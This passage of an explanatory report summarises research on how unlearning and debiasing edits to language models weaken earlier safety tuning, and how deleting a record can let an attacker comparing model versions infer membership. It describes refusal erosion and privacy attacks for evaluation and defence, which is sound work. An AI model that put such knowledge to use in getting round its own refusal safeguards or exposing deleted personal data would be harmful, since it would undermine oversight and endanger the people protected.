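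The fairness score comes from *StereoSet* (2020), whose fill-in-the-blank sentences each describe a member of some group. The blank can be filled with a stereotype, its opposite, or something unrelated. Let $\text{SS}$ be the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite. Meng and colleagues define fairness risk as $|\text{SS}-50|/50$, so a model scores 0.3 whether $\text{SS}$ is 65 or 35. A later edit that makes a balanced model favor the opposites of stereotypes therefore also counts as a loss of fairness protection.

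### Three checkpoints and the Relative Regression Rate

Call the starting model $M_0$. The first edit turns it into $M_1$, and the second edit turns $M_1$ into $M_2$. Let $S_1$ be the score for the risk that the first edit targets and $S_2$ the score for the risk that the second targets, with higher scores meaning more risk. Each edit's gain is the reduction it achieves in its own target risk:

$$G_1 = S_1(M_0) - S_1(M_1), \qquad G_2 = S_2(M_1) - S_2(M_2).$$

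$G_2$ starts from $M_1$ so that the second edit gets no credit for anything the first one did. The Relative Regression Rate (RRR) is the fraction of the first edit's gain that the second edit reverses:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{S_1(M_2) - S_1(M_1)}{G_1}.$$

An RRR of 0 means the second edit left the earlier protection unchanged. At 1, the first risk is back at its starting level, and above 1 it is higher than before the first edit. A negative value means the second edit reduced the first risk further. The formula makes sense only when the first edit reduced that risk, so the team computed RRR only where $G_1$ was positive.

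An RRR of 1 after DPO or CAT means that the model has lost whatever that additional training contributed. The model may still refuse some requests, because $M_0$ already had its maker's safety training.

### A deletion and a debiasing edit that weakened refusals

On Gemma-2-2B, DPO lowered the attack success rate from 0.5685 to 0.4051. The team then used NPO to remove the forget-set authors, which reduced extraction strength from 0.9761 to 0.0512. Before the deletion, the model could recite nearly every answer from the question alone. Afterwards, it typically needed about 95 percent of an answer to complete the rest. A developer who tested only the deletion would have considered it a clear success.

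The attack success rate, however, rose to 0.5190. The second edit had undone 0.1139 of the 0.1634 that DPO had gained:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{0.5190 - 0.4051}{0.5685 - 0.4051} = \frac{0.1139}{0.1634} = 0.697.$$

About 689 of the 1,212 answers were harmful at the start, 491 after the safety tuning, and 629 after the deletion. The forget set contained only biographies of invented writers, so it included no instructions to help with fraud or write abuse.

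The second example is a fairness edit on Qwen2.5-7B. CAT had brought this model's attack success rate down to 0.0058, or about 7 harmful answers in 1,212. A task-vector edit then reduced the model's bias but raised the attack success rate to 0.2871, or about 348 harmful answers. The RRR was only 0.417, which implies that the attack success rate before CAT was about 0.68.

| | Gemma-2-2B: DPO, then NPO | Qwen2.5-7B: CAT, then task-vector edit |
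|---|---|---|
| Attack success at the start | 0.5685 | about 0.68 |
| After the safety tuning | 0.4051 | 0.0058 |
| After the later edit | 0.5190 | 0.2871 |
| Increase from the later edit | 0.1139 | 0.2813 |
| RRR | 0.697 | 0.417 |

The deletion on Gemma had the higher RRR, but the debiasing on Qwen added about two and a half times as many harmful answers. Qwen's RRR is lower because RRR divides the safety lost by the safety CAT had gained, and that gain was larger on Qwen, at about 0.67. A developer who set a limit of 0.5 on RRR, for example, would reject the Gemma edit and release a Qwen model that gives harmful answers about fifty times as often as it did before debiasing.

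The absolute increase in attack success rate doesn't show what share of the safety gain was lost. A rise of 0.05 is minor if safety tuning had lowered the rate by 0.6 and the rate is still low, but it cancels the whole benefit if tuning had lowered the rate by only 0.05. The final rate also matters. Even after its large loss, the Qwen model gave fewer harmful answers than the Gemma model did at any of its three checkpoints. Anyone deciding whether to release an edited model therefore needs all three attack success rates, since RRR alone shows neither the size of the loss nor the remaining risk.

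The same caution applies to negative values. The most negative RRR in the experiment, −2.864, came from a task-vector edit applied after DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. The edit did reduce harmful answers further, and by more than DPO had, but the value is so extreme partly because DPO had reduced them only a little on that model. The attack success rate was about 0.68 before DPO and cannot fall below zero, so this RRR is possible only if DPO had lowered the rate by no more than about 0.18.

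### How often a later edit weakened safety

Of the 144 ordered pairs, 57 were conflicts. The table groups the pairs by the risks that the two edits targeted, with 24 pairs in each row. The row counts are sums of the individual RRR values that Meng and colleagues report.

| First edit | Later edit | Conflicts | Largest RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Privacy | 9 | 0.697 |
| Safety | Fairness | 9 | 0.798 |
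| Privacy | Safety | 8 | 0.053 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 1 | 0.125 |
| Fairness | Safety | 17 | 0.724 |
| Fairness | Privacy | 13 | 0.389 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to a safety-tuned model. In 18 of 48 pairs, a later edit met its goal but also made the model more likely to give harmful answers. Deletion and debiasing each accounted for nine of these, so neither looks safer on this evidence.

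The number of conflicts equals the number of pairs with a positive RRR, so in every case where the earlier protection got worse, the later edit had succeeded at its own task.

Still, the number of conflicts is weak evidence by itself, because an increase in harmful answers of any size counts as one. When Unbias followed CAT on Qwen2.5-7B, the RRR was 0.002, or about two extra harmful answers in 1,212. This counts as a conflict, just as the 341 extra answers after the task-vector edit do. If later edits had no real effect on refusals and the scores moved only by chance, the scores would still rise in about half the pairs, more than the 18 of 48 that the team observed.

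The sizes of the changes are more informative. A cutoff of a tenth of the first edit's safety gain is arbitrary but excludes trivial changes. The later edit reversed more than a tenth of the gain in 10 of the 48 pairs, again split equally between privacy and fairness edits. It increased the gain by more than a tenth in 23 pairs, and the change was smaller in the other 15.

Later edits strengthened safety more often than they weakened it. In 30 of the 48 pairs, the second edit lowered the attack success rate from its level after safety tuning. With DPO as the first edit, all four later edits lowered the rate on Llama-3-8B and on both Qwen models. Unlearning or debiasing may have made the models worse at producing harmful text, for instance because stereotyped sentences and toxic answers have much in common. A less welcome possibility is that some models became worse at answering anything,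 which would also lower the rate because an incoherent reply to a harmful request does not count as harmful.

Meng and colleagues checked for general damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Most of the edited models scored close to their unedited versions, so the conflicts are unlikely to come from a broad collapse in ability. The scores are weaker evidence about the improvements, because a model can pick the right option and still write poor answers to open questions.

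The results also varied with the model and with the method of safety tuning. On Gemma-2-2B, all four later edits weakened what DPO had achieved, with RRR between 0.132 and 0.798. On the same model, three of the four strengthened what CAT had achieved. NPO gives a good illustration of how little one result carries over to another:

- On Llama-3.2-1B, NPO after DPO raised the attack success rate from 0.4670 to 0.5095.
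- On the same model, NPO after CAT lowered it from 0.2954 to 0.2591.
- On Gemma-7B, NPO after DPO lowered it from 0.2673 to 0.1444, although the same sequence had caused the loss on Gemma-2-2B.

NPO removed the target data in all three cases. A published result showing that a method preserved refusals on one model is therefore only weak evidence that it will do so on another.

Applying these results to companies' main products would be a guess, because those products use models many times larger than the largest one tested here, which has 8 billion parameters. The smaller model of each family had 34 conflicts across all its pairs, against 23 for the larger, which might suggest that the problem fades with size. In the safety-first pairs, however, the counts were close, at 10 and 8. Training also differs along with size, because Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-2B belong to different generations, as do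 the two Llama models.

A more basic limit is that the team trained each pair only once. Averaging over three rounds of answers reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers. With 1,212 answers, that randomness gives an attack success rate a standard error of at most about 0.014, which is too small to explain a rise of 0.1139 or 0.2813. But training also involves randomness, for example in the order of the examples, so a second run of NPO on the same Gemma model could turn out differently. Meng and colleagues therefore describe their counts as a record of these runs, not an estimate of how often conflicts occur. In the paper's first version, they scored safety and privacy differently, counted 56 conflicts (38.9 percent), reported an RRR of 1.02 for DPO followed by RMU on Llama-3.2-1B (0.310 in the current version), and attributed conflicts to the two edits relying on the same few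 layers.

### Changing the order of the edits

Two edits may conflict in one order but not in the other. On Llama-3.2-1B, RMU applied after DPO reversed 31 percent of DPO's safety gain. In the reverse order, the RRR was −0.058, meaning that DPO did not bring back any of the deleted data and slightly reduced extraction strength.

The two figures measure different risks, so they do not show that the second order is better. The first is how much safety remains after a deletion, and the second is how much of a deletion persists after safety tuning, which does not indicate how safe the final model is. To choose between the orders, a developer would have to compare the two final models on both risks.

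Of the 72 combinations of a model and two edits with different targets, 35 had a conflict in one order but not the other, which gives a rough idea of how often reordering could help. Another 26 had no conflict in either order, and the remaining 11 had a conflict in both. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, Unbias reversed 80 percent of DPO's safety gain and DPO reversed 40 percent of Unbias's fairness gain, so developers combining these two edits on this model could not avoid a conflict by swapping their order.

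In practice, companies often can't choose the order, because deletion requests arrive after release. They can, however, repeat the safety tuning after each deletion. ConflictEval did not test sequences of three edits, but the pairs in which privacy came first give some indication of whether repeating the tuning would revive the deleted data. The effect was small. Safety tuning partly reversed the deletion in eight of 24 pairs, and never by more than 5.3 percent of the gain.

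This is encouraging for a company with deletion requests to process, but the score can miss some changes. Several RRR values after NPO on the two Gemma models are exactly zero. Extraction strength changes only when the model's top choice of token changes at a point that affects the exact match. An answer can therefore become more probable without changing the score, and a paraphrased question might show a revival that the original question does not.

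Repeating safety tuning after debiasing looks much riskier. CAT reversed 19 to 72 percent of the earlier fairness gain in each of the 12 pairs where it came second. No other sequence of edits produced a conflict on all six models. Each result comes from a single training run, but the consistency across six models and two debiasing methods makes chance a less likely explanation. A company that debiased its model and then used CAT to restore weakened refusals could lose much of the debiasing. DPO did less damage when applied after debiasing, with conflicts in 5 of 12 pairs and a largest RRR of 0.403.

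Privacy edits weakened earlier debiasing in 13 of 24 pairs, while debiasing weakened an earlier deletion in only one. The man's deletion request could therefore make the model slightly more likely to assume that nurses are women, even if its refusals stayed the same. Part of the difference between the two results may come from the measures. The fairness score changes whenever the model's preference shifts in either direction, so it is much easier to disturb than an exact match.

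### Opposing changes in the activations

A deletion step makes a model less safe when the gradients of the deletion loss and the safety loss point in broadly opposite directions. Meng and colleagues looked for a similar opposition in the model's activations. They hypothesized that the first edit protects the model partly by moving its activations in a certain direction, and that a conflict can arise when the second edit moves them back.

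The team examined 11 of the 144 pairs in detail. For safety, they averaged the starting model's activations in each layer over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $v$ that separates the two kinds of request. For privacy, they contrasted the true answers about the invented authors with altered answers to the same questions. For fairness, they contrasted stereotyped sentences with anti-stereotyped ones.

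A direction that separates two sets of text may not affect what the model does. The team therefore pushed the starting model's activations a short way along $v$ and a short way in the opposite direction, and kept $v$ only if pushing along it made the risky behavior more likely than pushing against it did. Generating and judging full answers for every layer would have taken a lot of computation, so they used a proxy. For safety, it was how much more likely the model was to produce the opening words of a compliant answer than those of a refusal.

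The next step was to find out whether the first edit depended on movement along $v$. The team took the edited model $M_1$ and cancelled the part of the change that lay in this direction, leaving the rest alone:

$$h(M_1) \leftarrow h(M_1) - v\,v^\top\big[h(M_1) - h(M_0)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the chosen layer. The term $v^\top[h(M_1)-h(M_0)]$ is how far the first edit moved the activation along $v$, and subtracting it returns the activation to its original position along $v$. If the proxy for risk then rises, the movement was supporting the protection. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect.

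Finally, they measured how far, and which way, the second edit moved the activations along the same direction. Suppose DPO had shifted them three units away from the harmful side. If NPO then shifted them two units back towards it, NPO would have cancelled most of DPO's shift. A further shift of one unit away would instead have reinforced it.

The earlier protection had regressed in eight of the 11 cases. The second edit opposed the first edit's shift in all eight of those cases and in none of the other three. If opposition and regression were unrelated, a match this exact would occur in about one in 165 random arrangements. The team also used separate data to find the directions, select them and measure the shifts, which guards against directions that fit only the examples used to find them.

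Meng and colleagues selected only 11 of the 144 pairs, choosing them to include different outcomes, and two pairs of edits appear in both orders, so the cases are neither a random sample nor fully independent. The pattern might not hold in the other 133 pairs, particularly those with very small regressions. Opposing shifts could also accompany a loss of protection without causing it, although a training penalty the team designed against them did reduce the regression in six of the conflicting cases. The team presents opposition as one possible route to a conflict and does not rule out others.

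The explanation fits the uneven results better than a general claim that further training weakens refusals. The same deletion can push activations in opposite directions in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-7B, and a second edit that pushes in the same direction as the first would strengthen the earlier protection. But a developer cannot predict the outcome just from knowing which two methods are used. The team could measure the second edit's shift only after making the edit, and by then a developer could count the harmful answers directly.

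## Side effects of fairness and privacy edits: the CrossRiskEval study

ConflictEval scores only the two risks that each sequence of edits targets. A debiasing edit could make a model more likely to reveal personal information, and a developer who measured only bias and harmful answers would miss this change. CrossRiskEval measures such side effects after a single edit.

Meng, Cong and colleagues published the study in 2025 as *From Defender to Devil?* and revised it in 2026 as *One Risk Down, Another Up*. The revised version covers 32 edited models. The team made 18 of them by applying each of six edits separately to three chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which already had some safety training from their makers. Two of the edits were for safety (DPO and Safe Unlearning, which trains a model to unlearn harmful answers), two for fairness (Unbias and task-vector editing)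 and two for privacy (NPO and RMU). Other researchers had edited and published the remaining 14 models.

### Nine measures of risk

The team measured three risks for each purpose:

| Purpose | Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Misuse | The model does not refuse harmful requests |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | It refuses harmless questions |
| Safety | Toxicity | It writes text that Perspective API, an automatic rater, scores as toxic |
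| Fairness | Bias recognition | It fails to tell stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | It agrees with stereotyped statements |
| Fairness | Bias query | It does not refuse questions that presuppose a stereotype |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Its judgments about privacy differ from people's |
| Privacy | Privacy query | It does not refuse requests for private information |
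| Privacy | Privacy leakage | It completes real people's email addresses correctly |

To compute the misuse score, a classifier labels each answer to a harmful request as a refusal or not. Unlike ConflictEval's attack success rate, the score counts every non-refusal, even an evasive or incoherent answer that gives the user nothing harmful. An edit that damages a model's writing could therefore raise its misuse score and lower its attack success rate.

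If two of the tests shared questions, a change in one score would automatically appear in the other. The team checked all 15.2 million pairs of test items for overlap and found no exact duplicates. Only one pair that met the loosest similarity threshold came from tests with different purposes, and its two items described different situations.

### Percentage changes over five runs

The team ran each test five times before the edit and five times after it, using the same five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a model's answers. The Relative Change Rate (RCR) compares the two averages:

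$$\text{RCR} = \frac{\bar S_{\text{after}} - \bar S_{\text{before}}}{\bar S_{\text{before}}} \times 100\%.$$

A paired t-test then estimates whether the change is larger than chance would explain. For each seed, subtract the score before the edit from the score after it. If $\bar d$ is the average of the five differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{5}}.$$

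With five pairs, a result is significant at the 5 percent level if $t$ is above 2.78 or below −2.78. The average difference, in either direction, must therefore be at least about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences.

A small change can pass this test if it is consistent across runs. NPO raised the bias recognition score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.5900 to 0.5990, which is less than one percentage point, but the change passes easily because the scores hardly varied between runs. The test also doesn't account for randomness in training, because all five runs after an edit use the same edited model.

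### How many other risks changed

Each edited model has six measures outside the edit's own purpose, which makes 192 possible comparisons. The team retained 166 of them, 97 for its own edits and 69 for the published models. (It also gives the figure for published models as 73, which does not fit the total.) The change was significant in 128 of the 166 comparisons (77.1 percent). If edits had no side effects, about eight changes would be significant by chance.

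For the team's own 18 edits, the significant changes divide as follows:

| Purpose of the edit | Other risks that rose | Other risks that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 17 |
| Fairness | 22 | 8 |
| Privacy | 11 | 12 |

Edits are therefore very likely to have side effects, but these are improvements as often as losses, except after fairness edits. Safety edits lowered other risks about twice as often as they raised them. This may be partly because two of the six other measures, bias query and privacy query, improve whenever a model refuses more. Refusals cannot explain every improvement, though, because DPO also cut the bias agreement score of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.75 to 0.29.

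Much of the damage from fairness edits was to privacy. Unbias made all three models' judgments about privacy less like people's. On Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation between the two fell from 0.68 to 0.56. Task-vector editing had a more practical effect. It made every model readier to answer requests for private information:

| Model | Requests not refused before | After task-vector editing | Increase in points | RCR |
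|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.0% | 19.9% | 14.9 | +299% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 77.7% | 31.5 | +68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4% | 26.3% | 23.9 | +1,014% |

RCR is a poor way to rank these results. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most refusals but has by far the lowest RCR, because it started from a much higher score. The edited Gemma model still refused more of these requests than the unedited Llama-3.1-8B did, despite an RCR of over 1,000 percent. Like RRR, RCR can be interpreted only alongside the scores used to calculate it.

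Still, the three results agree in direction, and none of them is small. A company that used this edit to stop its model from assuming that nurses are women could also make the model more willing to help someone find a nurse's home address. Such a change would be hard to detect from tests of general ability, because the largest drop in MMLU score for any of the 18 edits was 2.36 percentage points, after task-vector editing on Gemma-2-2B.

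### What happened to refusals of harmful requests

On Llama-3.2-1B, NPO raised the misuse score from 0.3712 to 0.5020:

$$\text{RCR} = \frac{0.5020 - 0.3712}{0.3712} = 35.2\%.$$

Before the deletion, the model failed to refuse about 37 in 100 harmful requests, and afterwards about 50. On the other two models, the same method lowered the misuse score. The next table gives this score and, after the slash, the share of harmless questions that the model refused:

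| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.371 / 0.396 | 0.468 / 0.371 | 0.190 / 0.478 |
| Unbias | 0.349 / 0.424 | 0.451 / 0.388 | 0.209 / 0.459 |
| Task-vector editing | 0.361 / 0.450 | 0.501 / 0.347 | 0.297 / 0.417 |
| NPO | 0.502 / 0.373 | 0.409 / 0.400 | 0.160 / 0.522 |

Of these nine edits, only NPO on Llama-3.2-1B and task-vector editing on Gemma-2-2B raised the misuse score by more than five points. Five lowered it. Deletion and debiasing can clearly weaken refusals, but they usually did not on these models.

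In all nine cases, the two scores moved in opposite directions. Models that refused fewer harmful requests also refused fewer harmless questions, and models that refused more of one refused more of the other. RMU followed the same pattern on both Llama models. Several of the individual changes could be due to chance, but the consistent pattern suggests that the edits mostly changed the models' general tendency to refuse. If so, the models can still recognize harm, and a modest amount of further safety tuning might shift that tendency back.

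The result could also be a measurement error, because the same classifier counts refusals in both tests. If an edit changes how a model phrases its refusals and the classifier misses the new wording, it would record fewer refusals of harmful and harmless requests alike, even though the model refused as often as before. TrustLLM, the benchmark that introduced the classifier, reports that its decisions are close to those of human raters and GPT-4. This supports using the classifier on ordinary chat models but does not establish that it works equally well on heavily edited ones. Human readers could check for this error by reviewing a sample of answers from before and after an edit.

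On Gemma-2-2B, NPO strengthened refusals in CrossRiskEval but weakened them in ConflictEval. This may be because ConflictEval applied NPO to a model that had already undergone DPO and fine-tuning on the invented authors.

### A matching amount of harmless training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so an increase in misuse after NPO might not be caused by deletion. To test this, the team took four cases in which an edit had raised some other risk and trained the same starting models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using as much computation as the edit had.

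| Edit and model | Risk | Change after the edit | Change after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO on Llama-3.2-1B | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Unbias on Llama-3.2-1B | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Unbias on Llama-3.1-8B | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Task-vector editing on Gemma-2-2B | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In the NPO case, using the same amount of computation to train on harmless mathematics examples slightly lowered the misuse score, so the computation alone does not explain the increase. The same is true for Unbias on Llama-3.1-8B.

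In the other two cases, further training of any kind may explain part of the effect. On Gemma, mathematics training produced about a third of the increase in misuse that task-vector editing did. On Llama-3.2-1B, it had a little over a quarter of the effect of Unbias, if the reported increase of 10.1 percent is right. However, the team also gives the score after mathematics training as 0.38, which would be an increase of about 18 percent, or half the effect of Unbias. In every case, the edit still did more damage than the mathematics training.

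The comparison also leaves open whether the data or the training objective weakens refusals, because teaching a model mathematics differs from deletion in both. NPO lowers the probability of certain answers, and this might weaken refusals even when the answers are harmless, such as answers about the history of chess. Applying NPO to harmless text would separate the two explanations. Equal computation also doesn't guarantee an equal change to the weights, so an edit that moved the weights further than the mathematics training did could have larger side effects for that reason alone.

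### Which published models had a safeguard to lose

The published models are useful because their makers chose the methods and settings themselves, with no thought of this experiment. Nine of the 14 had a fairness or privacy purpose, and the misuse score rose in eight of them. That seems alarming until one looks at the starting models:

| Edited model | Starting model | Misuse before | Misuse after |
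|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA-7B (fairness) | Llama-2-7B, not safety-tuned | 0.691 | 0.915 |
| DAMA-13B (fairness) | Llama-2-13B, not safety-tuned | 0.400 | 0.649 |
| Mistral SFT (fairness) | Mistral-7B-Instruct, no moderation mechanism | 0.226 | 0.325 |
| Mistral DPO (fairness) | Mistral-7B-Instruct, no moderation mechanism | 0.226 | 0.292 |
| Gradient ascent (privacy) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, safety-tuned | 0.024 | 0.019 |
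| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions (privacy) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, safety-tuned | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on other text (privacy) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, safety-tuned | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| Preference optimization (privacy) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, safety-tuned | 0.024 | 0.102 |
| Differential privacy | Llama-2-7B, not safety-tuned | 0.728 | 0.851 |

DAMA looks for the parts of a model that carry gender bias and changes only their weights. It produced the largest increases in the table, 22 and 25 points. But it was applied to Llama-2 models that had only been pretrained and never taught to refuse anything, so there was no safeguard for the edit to remove. DAMA may well be dangerous to a safety-tuned model, but these two results are poor evidence for that.

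The classifier may also be unreliable. It labeled the unedited Llama-2-7B's responses as refusals for about 80 percent of harmless questions but only 31 percent of harmful requests. Those rates are hard to believe for a model with no refusal training. A model that has only been pretrained often continues a question with more text instead of answering it, and the classifier may mistake some of this text for refusals.

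The two Mistral edits are harder to judge because they weakened a protection that the model's maker had never promised. Both aimed to reduce gender bias, one through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on examples of good answers, and the other through DPO. Even without a moderation mechanism, the unedited model refused about 77 percent of the harmful requests. That figure fell to 68 percent after the SFT edit and 71 percent after the DPO edit.

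With differential privacy, developers add noise during training so that no single record influences the model much. The two scores come from a model fine-tuned on court cases in the ordinary way and another fine-tuned on them with noise. This is not a post-hoc edit in the usual sense, and again the model had no safety tuning to weaken.

The other four edits, all to Llama-2-7B-Chat, applied deletion methods to news articles. Boyi Wei and colleagues had made these models to study copyright takedowns, but a developer might use the same methods on personal data. Gradient ascent alone slightly lowered the misuse score. The other three methods raised it. Preference optimization, which trains the model to answer questions about the deleted text with a phrase such as "I don't know", raised it the most.

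Preference optimization raised the misuse score by 325 percent, which means the model complied with fewer than eight more harmful requests in 100. It still refused about 90 percent of them, far more than any of the three unedited chat models in the controlled experiment. The loss could matter in a product with millions of users, but the percentage makes it look like a near-total failure. The percentages for some of the published models also changed considerably after the first version of the study, which is another reason to rely on the scores themselves. For DAMA-7B, the first version reported 72 percent, while the current scores give 32 percent.

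The three edits that raised misuse also made the model refuse more harmless questions. The unedited model refused 10.5 percent of them, while the edited versions refused between 14.9 and 21.5 percent. A general shift towards refusing less would have lowered that figure, as happened in the controlled experiment. The edits seem instead to have made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and making it refuse more would not fix that.

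### Direct questions and extraction tests

The privacy query test measures how often the model refuses direct requests for someone's private information. The leakage test gives the model a sentence to complete, such as "the email address of [name] is". Some versions first show the model a few real names with their addresses. The addresses come from the emails of Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. An answer counts as a leak only if it matches the real address exactly.

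Safety tuning teaches a model to react to requests, so a direct question about someone's address is likely to trigger a refusal. An unfinished sentence contains no obvious request, so the model may continue it with the most likely text, which may be the address if it is still in the weights. An unfinished sentence is therefore a better test of whether the model can produce the address, because a direct question mainly tests whether the model refuses.

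The clearest example is a published version of Mistral-7B-Instruct that other researchers had edited with Safe Unlearning. The model refused every direct request for private information both before and after the edit, but its leakage score rose from 0.338 to 0.541. A developer who tested it only with direct requests would have missed this increase.

Something similar happened with bias. The model refused every question that presupposed a stereotype, both before and after the edit. But when the team asked whether it agreed with stereotyped statements, its agreement rose from 19 percent before the edit to 49 percent after, so its refusals did not show that it was free of bias.

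In the first version of the study, Meng, Cong and colleagues concluded from such cases that safety edits often create a false sense of security. The controlled experiment gives weaker support for this conclusion. Safe Unlearning barely changed leakage on any of the three models, and it lowered their agreement with stereotypes. DPO reduced the direct answers and average leakage on all three. The Mistral result seems to show what one kind of test can miss rather than a typical effect of safety tuning.

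Extraction tests can miss damage too. Task-vector editing made Llama-3.1-8B much more likely to answer direct requests for private information, an increase of 31.5 points, but its leakage score stayed at about 0.43. The edit weakened the model's refusals to discuss private matters, which the leakage test does not measure, without increasing the number of addresses it had memorized.

The leakage scores also need careful interpretation. Many Enron addresses consist of a first name, a dot, a last name and the company's domain. A model that has just seen a few examples can guess the next address without having memorized it, so a higher score may partly reflect better guessing. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores also varied widely between runs. The unedited model averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so only the largest changes on that model are informative.

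### Neurons with opposite effects on two risks

To find out how an edit for one purpose could change another risk, the team looked inside the models in seven cases. The edit had raised another risk in five of these cases and lowered one in the other two. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one activation.

The first step was to measure each neuron's effect on a risky answer. Let $P(v)$ be the probability that the model gives the risky answer when the neuron's activation is $v$, and let $\bar v$ be its normal activation for that prompt. The neuron's attribution score is

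$$\text{Attr} = \bar v \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar v)\, d\alpha = P(\bar v) - P(0).$$

The integral adds up the changes in the risky answer's probability as the activation grows from zero to its normal value. For a single neuron, this equals the probability with the neuron working normally minus the probability with it switched off. The score is positive if the neuron makes the risky answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The researchers approximated the integral in small steps, summed the scores over many prompts and kept the neurons with the largest effects.

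They then compared the lists for two risks. A conflict-entangled neuron is on both lists but with opposite signs. Suppose a neuron makes private answers more likely and harmful answers less likely. A privacy edit that weakens this neuron reduces leaks, but it also reduces the neuron's suppression of harmful answers. For NPO and misuse on Llama-3.2-1B, they found 83 such neurons out of about 131,000, spread over 15 of the model's 16 layers.

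Finding these neurons does not prove that they caused the increase in misuse. The team therefore ran the edited model but set the selected neurons back to the activations they had in the unedited one. It measured the result with a proxy, the probability of words that indicate a risky answer. In the NPO case, the edit had raised this probability from 0.2377 to 0.3085, and restoring the neurons brought it down to 0.2414. The share of the increase that restoration reversed is

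$$\frac{0.3085 - 0.2414}{0.3085 - 0.2377} = 94.8\%.$$

As a control, the researchers restored 200 other sets of neurons that had no strong link to the risks. Each set had the same number of neurons in each layer and similar activations. On average, restoring these sets left the probability slightly higher than it was after the edit. The effect therefore depends on which neurons the researchers restore, not just on returning part of the model to something closer to how it was before the edit.

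In the five cases where an edit had raised another risk, restoration reversed between 21.5 and 94.8 percent of the increase, while the control sets reversed at most 3.5 percent. The lowest figure was for Unbias on Llama-3.1-8B, where nearly four fifths of the increase remained. Other neurons or other parts of the network must account for the rest. In the two cases where an edit had lowered another risk, restoration undid 27.5 and 37.7 percent of the improvement, though the 27.5 percent result was not significantly better than its controls.

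These tests are good evidence that shared neurons are one route from an edit to its side effects. They provide little evidence of how common that route is, because the team chose seven cases from a large number of comparisons. The proxy is also much narrower than the misuse score, which depends on complete answers to many requests. Restoring a neuron might bring back the private data or the bias that the edit was meant to remove, so it is a way to study an edited model, not to repair it. The team has also tried freezing such neurons during training, so the edit cannot change them directly.

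## When deleting some records harms other people or groups

ConflictEval and CrossRiskEval give a model one score for each risk, averaged over many questions. The average can stay the same while a deletion harms particular people. Removing one man's forum post might expose someone else's data, make the model less accurate for a group he belongs to, or even draw attention to the man himself.

Researchers first studied these effects in classifiers, models that sort records into categories. Small classifiers take so little computation to train that researchers can retrain them thousands of times and see exactly what a deletion changed. Less evidence comes from language models, and some results may not carry over to them.

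### How membership inference works

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive even if it reveals nothing new about the record's contents. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient has the disease.

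The attack relies on models being more confident about records they trained on than about new ones. To learn to detect this difference, the attacker trains imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, so they can train a classifier to tell the two kinds of record apart by the model's confidence. The attack works best on overfitted models, which perform much better on their training data than on new data. If a model performs equally well on both, the attack does little better than guessing.

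### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

Chen and colleagues showed that deleting a record can make the record easier to detect. Suppose a model estimates an 81 percent probability that a woman is a high earner. After an update, its estimate for her falls to 64 percent, while its estimates for other people hardly change. Neither number reveals much alone, but the drop suggests that the update removed her record.

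Chen and colleagues query both versions of the model with the same record, then give an attack classifier the two sets of probabilities or the difference between them. They train this classifier using 20 shadow models and copies of each that were retrained without one record. In the main experiment, they trained each target model on 5,000 records and deleted one record at a time by retraining from scratch.

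The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above a randomly chosen record that was never in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Data and model | AUC with the original model only | AUC with both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult, small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
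| Insta-NY (records with 169 features), logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), large neural network | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The ordinary attack on the decision tree did no better than guessing, so the people in the census data were well protected until one of them asked for deletion. The leak came from the difference between the model's versions before and after the deletion. The deletion itself was complete, because retraining from scratch removes a record's influence entirely.

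However, the risk varies greatly between models. On two of the three neural networks in the table, having both versions barely helped the attacker. Deleting several records together also helps hide each one. When the team removed 10 of the 5,000 records at once from a logistic regression model, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.842.

A language model is also a neural network, and one forum post is a far smaller share of its training data than one record in 5,000. If a company fully retrained the model without the post, the change might be too small to notice. A post-hoc edit could leave a much clearer trace. NPO lowers the probability of the deleted text, so someone with both versions could look for text that the old model reproduces and the new one does not. This is an inference from how NPO works, since Chen and colleagues tested only retraining and SISA. However, they cite work by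 Brockschmidt and others that found information leaking between two versions of natural language models, including after deletions.

Companies that publish their weights are the most exposed, because they cannot take the old version back from people who have downloaded it. An attacker with both versions and a guess at the man's address could check whether the old model gives that address and the new one does not. If so, the attempt to protect him would suggest that the address was real, as with the names that ChatGPT would not write.

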